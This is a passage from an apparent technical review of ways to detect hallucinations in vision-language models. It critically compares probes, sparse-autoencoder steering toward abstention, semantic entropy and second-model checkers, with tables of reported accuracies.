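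| What the classifier receives | Ovis2.5-2B, radiology | Ovis2.5-2B, all questions | Qwen3-VL-32B, radiology | Qwen3-VL-32B, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states with the picture | 75.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 61.2 |
| Difference between internal states with and without the picture | 97.4 | 91.8 | 96.0 | 77.4 |
| Words of the answer | 61.9 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 52.2 |

The first row is the relevant one for practical detection. The probes beat the text classifier by 7 to 13 points, so the internal states contain some information about mirages beyond the wording. Accuracy on all questions is still weak for the larger and newer model, at 61%. The test sets had at most 100 examples, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

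The results in the second row look far better, but those probes may mostly be recovering the labelling rule. The labels record whether the model's behaviour changes when the picture is removed, and the probes receive the resulting change in its internal states. If the run without the picture includes the model's refusal, the internal states of the two runs will differ for that reason alone. Anyone who has run the model without the picture can also apply the labelling rule directly and doesn't need a probe.

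The control is also less reassuring on a larger dataset without matched pairs, where the text classifier reached 68% to 82% and beat the ordinary probe on the main internal states in every comparison. On everyday questions, classifying the words of an answer may detect mirages at least as well as these probes do.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages arise in two ways: a model may answer from the text alone, or it may build a false image internally and answer from that. They base this on the better results for radiology, where the text of the questions reveals less about the answer. The idea is plausible, but one of their own checks counts against it. They trained separate probes for questions that seem to need the picture and for questions that don't, and found no improvement.

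They also report finding no sign of mirages in the vision encoder or the connector. But the matched pairs share the same picture, and the encoder processes only the picture, so its output is identical for both labels and no probe could separate them. The result is therefore little evidence about whether uncertainty in the visual tokens, the patch vectors that enter the language model, predicts misreadings. A fair test would compare different pictures with the same question and record how much each patch's vector shifts under tiny changes to the image. Even that test could miss an invented object, because the object may have no patch of its own.

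### Features linked to abstention

*Dr. No* goes further and changes a model's internal states to make it decline to answer. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts or behaviours.

To find the features linked to abstention, the researchers made 25,000 multiple-choice questions from GQA, each with the option "Unanswerable". A fifth were ordinary questions. For the rest, they paired a question with the wrong picture, asked about an absent object, built in a false assumption or removed the correct option. They then compared LLaVA-1.6's features when it correctly chose "Unanswerable" with its features when it correctly answered a question.

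One feature separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.998. However, the researchers read the feature just before the model wrote its answer and kept only cases where the model made the right choice, so the feature may only encode that the model is about to choose "Unanswerable". These cases can't show whether it also responds when the model wrongly answers an unanswerable question.

The method then strengthens features linked to abstention and weakens those linked to answering. If $h$ is the internal state, the new state is

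$$\tilde{h} = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_A - v_C).$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_C$ are the directions of the abstention and answering features, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $g$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that opens if the abstention features are already active. The gate is meant to leave ordinary questions unaffected. The procedure adds about 1% to the running time.

The main test is UNK-VQA, where some questions no longer fit their picture:

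| Setting | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Prompt telling the model to decline if necessary | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
| Declining when the model doubts its own answer | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3 |
| Fixed bonus for the "Unanswerable" option | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0 |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

The fixed bonus raises the score of one option by the same amount for every question. It detects nothing, which makes it a useful comparison. The row shows the bonus that did best on the test questions. The one chosen in advance on separate questions scored 36.3. Dr. No beats the best bonus by 0.7 points, so much of its gain could come from declining more often in general.

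MM-UPD provides better evidence of real detection. On this benchmark, a model gets credit only if it answers a solvable question and declines its unsolvable counterpart. For questions that don't fit the picture, Dr. No raised the benchmark score from 53.4% to 57.6%, a better result than any of the uncertainty scores achieved. When only the correct option was missing, Dr. No reached 30.2%, well below the 41.3% from token probability. The features evidently respond more to some reasons for declining than to others.

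The results are discouraging for clean, answerable pictures. Dr. No lost 16% of its correct answers on UNK-VQA's answerable questions, and the paper doesn't report how many wrong answers to those questions it turned into abstentions, so one can't tell whether it withheld hallucinations more often than correct answers. Its training data includes questions about absent objects, which might help with invented objects. But none of the examples it used to find features was a misreading of a picture that contains the answer. One could search for features of such misreadings by comparing correct and wrong answers to the same answerable questions.

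### Asking a second system

A second system can catch an error even if the first model repeats it every time. For object hallucinations, the obvious choice is an object detector. Software takes each noun from the description, such as "plant", has the detector search the image for it, and flags the noun if the detector finds nothing. In principle, this works well when a model describes a potted plant in a corner that is actually empty. It doesn't help with a misread chart, and it depends on how readily the detector accepts a vague shape as a match.

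Another VLM can check a wider range of claims, but it also makes mistakes. GAVIE's accuracy, for example, varies widely between benchmarks. It classified at most 51% of answers correctly on MM-Vet, but on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, it reached 87% and 89% for the two LLaVA-NeXT models, about 20 percentage points higher than VL-Uncertainty.

Newer checkers, such as Ahmed and colleagues' GPT-5.5 judge and Yang and colleagues' checking VLM, still make many mistakes on hard cases. Those cases were unusual, so the results don't show how often checkers err on photographs in general.

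How much a second system helps depends mainly on whether its errors overlap with those of the first. Suppose two models each get 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the software flags every disagreement:

| Errors | Both wrong | Questions flagged | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Half of them shared | 5% | 10% | 5.6% |
| All shared | 10% | 0% | 10% |

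The check removes 90% of the undetected mistakes if the models' errors are independent, but only half if the models share half of their errors. If they share all of their errors, it removes none, and their agreement may falsely reassure the user.

A VLM and the model used to check it will probably make some of the same mistakes. Two VLMs may use the same vision encoder and so fail to distinguish the same pictures. They may also have learned from similar text that dining tables come with chairs. A detector trained on COCO can pick up the annotators' mistakes, such as calling a scooter a motorcycle, and then confirm the same mistake in a VLM's output. A checker with a different encoder and different training data is therefore more useful than a slightly more accurate version of the model being checked.

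The first model's answer may influence the checker if the checker reads it before looking at the picture. Having the checker answer the question independently and then comparing the two answers avoids this.

### Choosing a detector

The next table compares the approaches. The figures in the last column come from different models and datasets, so only those from the FUSE comparison can be compared directly with each other.

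| Approach | Access needed | Extra work per answer | Errors it can catch | Performance on undamaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Word probabilities | Almost none | Hesitant answers | AUROC 0.72–0.83 for typical internal signals in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' tests |
| Semantic entropy | Answers only, if the software counts them | 5 to 50 more answers and a comparison of meanings | Answers that vary | AUROC 0.71–0.84 |
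| VL-Uncertainty | Answers only | 5 more answers, 5 rewordings and a comparison of meanings | Answers that vary under small changes | 64–82% classified correctly on MM-Vet |
| FUSE | Internal vectors and the vision encoder | 50 answers, plus an extra trained model | Answers that vary | AUROC 0.76–0.88 |
| Evidence removal | Answers, or probabilities for a finer measure | At least one more run and a way to find the evidence | Answers from expectation | AUROC 0.75 for Xiao and colleagues' score on captions, which also uses entropy |
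| Mirage probes | Internal states | Almost none after training | Answers that would be the same without the picture | No measure of wrong answers |
| Dr. No | Internal states and a sparse autoencoder | About 1% more time | Questions that don't fit the picture | No measure of wrong answers |
| Second system | Answers only | One run of another model | Errors the second system doesn't share | 22–51% classified correctly on MM-Vet for GAVIE |

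Semantic entropy is the best-supported option for someone who sees only a model's text. It needs no training, and its AUROC on VQAv2 was only about 0.04 below that of FUSE, which requires access to the model's internals. Sampling fifty answers to every question would be expensive in a commercial product, and sampling five gives a score too coarse to distinguish many levels of doubt. A developer could save money by resampling only when the first answer has low token probability, but this would miss the confident errors that the other signals might catch.

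For confident errors, the choice of test depends on which mistake the user is most worried about. If the worry is that the model gave a common default, such as an object's usual colour, covering the object is a simple test. Covering is useless for a digit on a medicine label, because a misread digit passes the test. A separate text-recognition program reading an enlarged crop of the original photograph has a better chance of finding that mistake.
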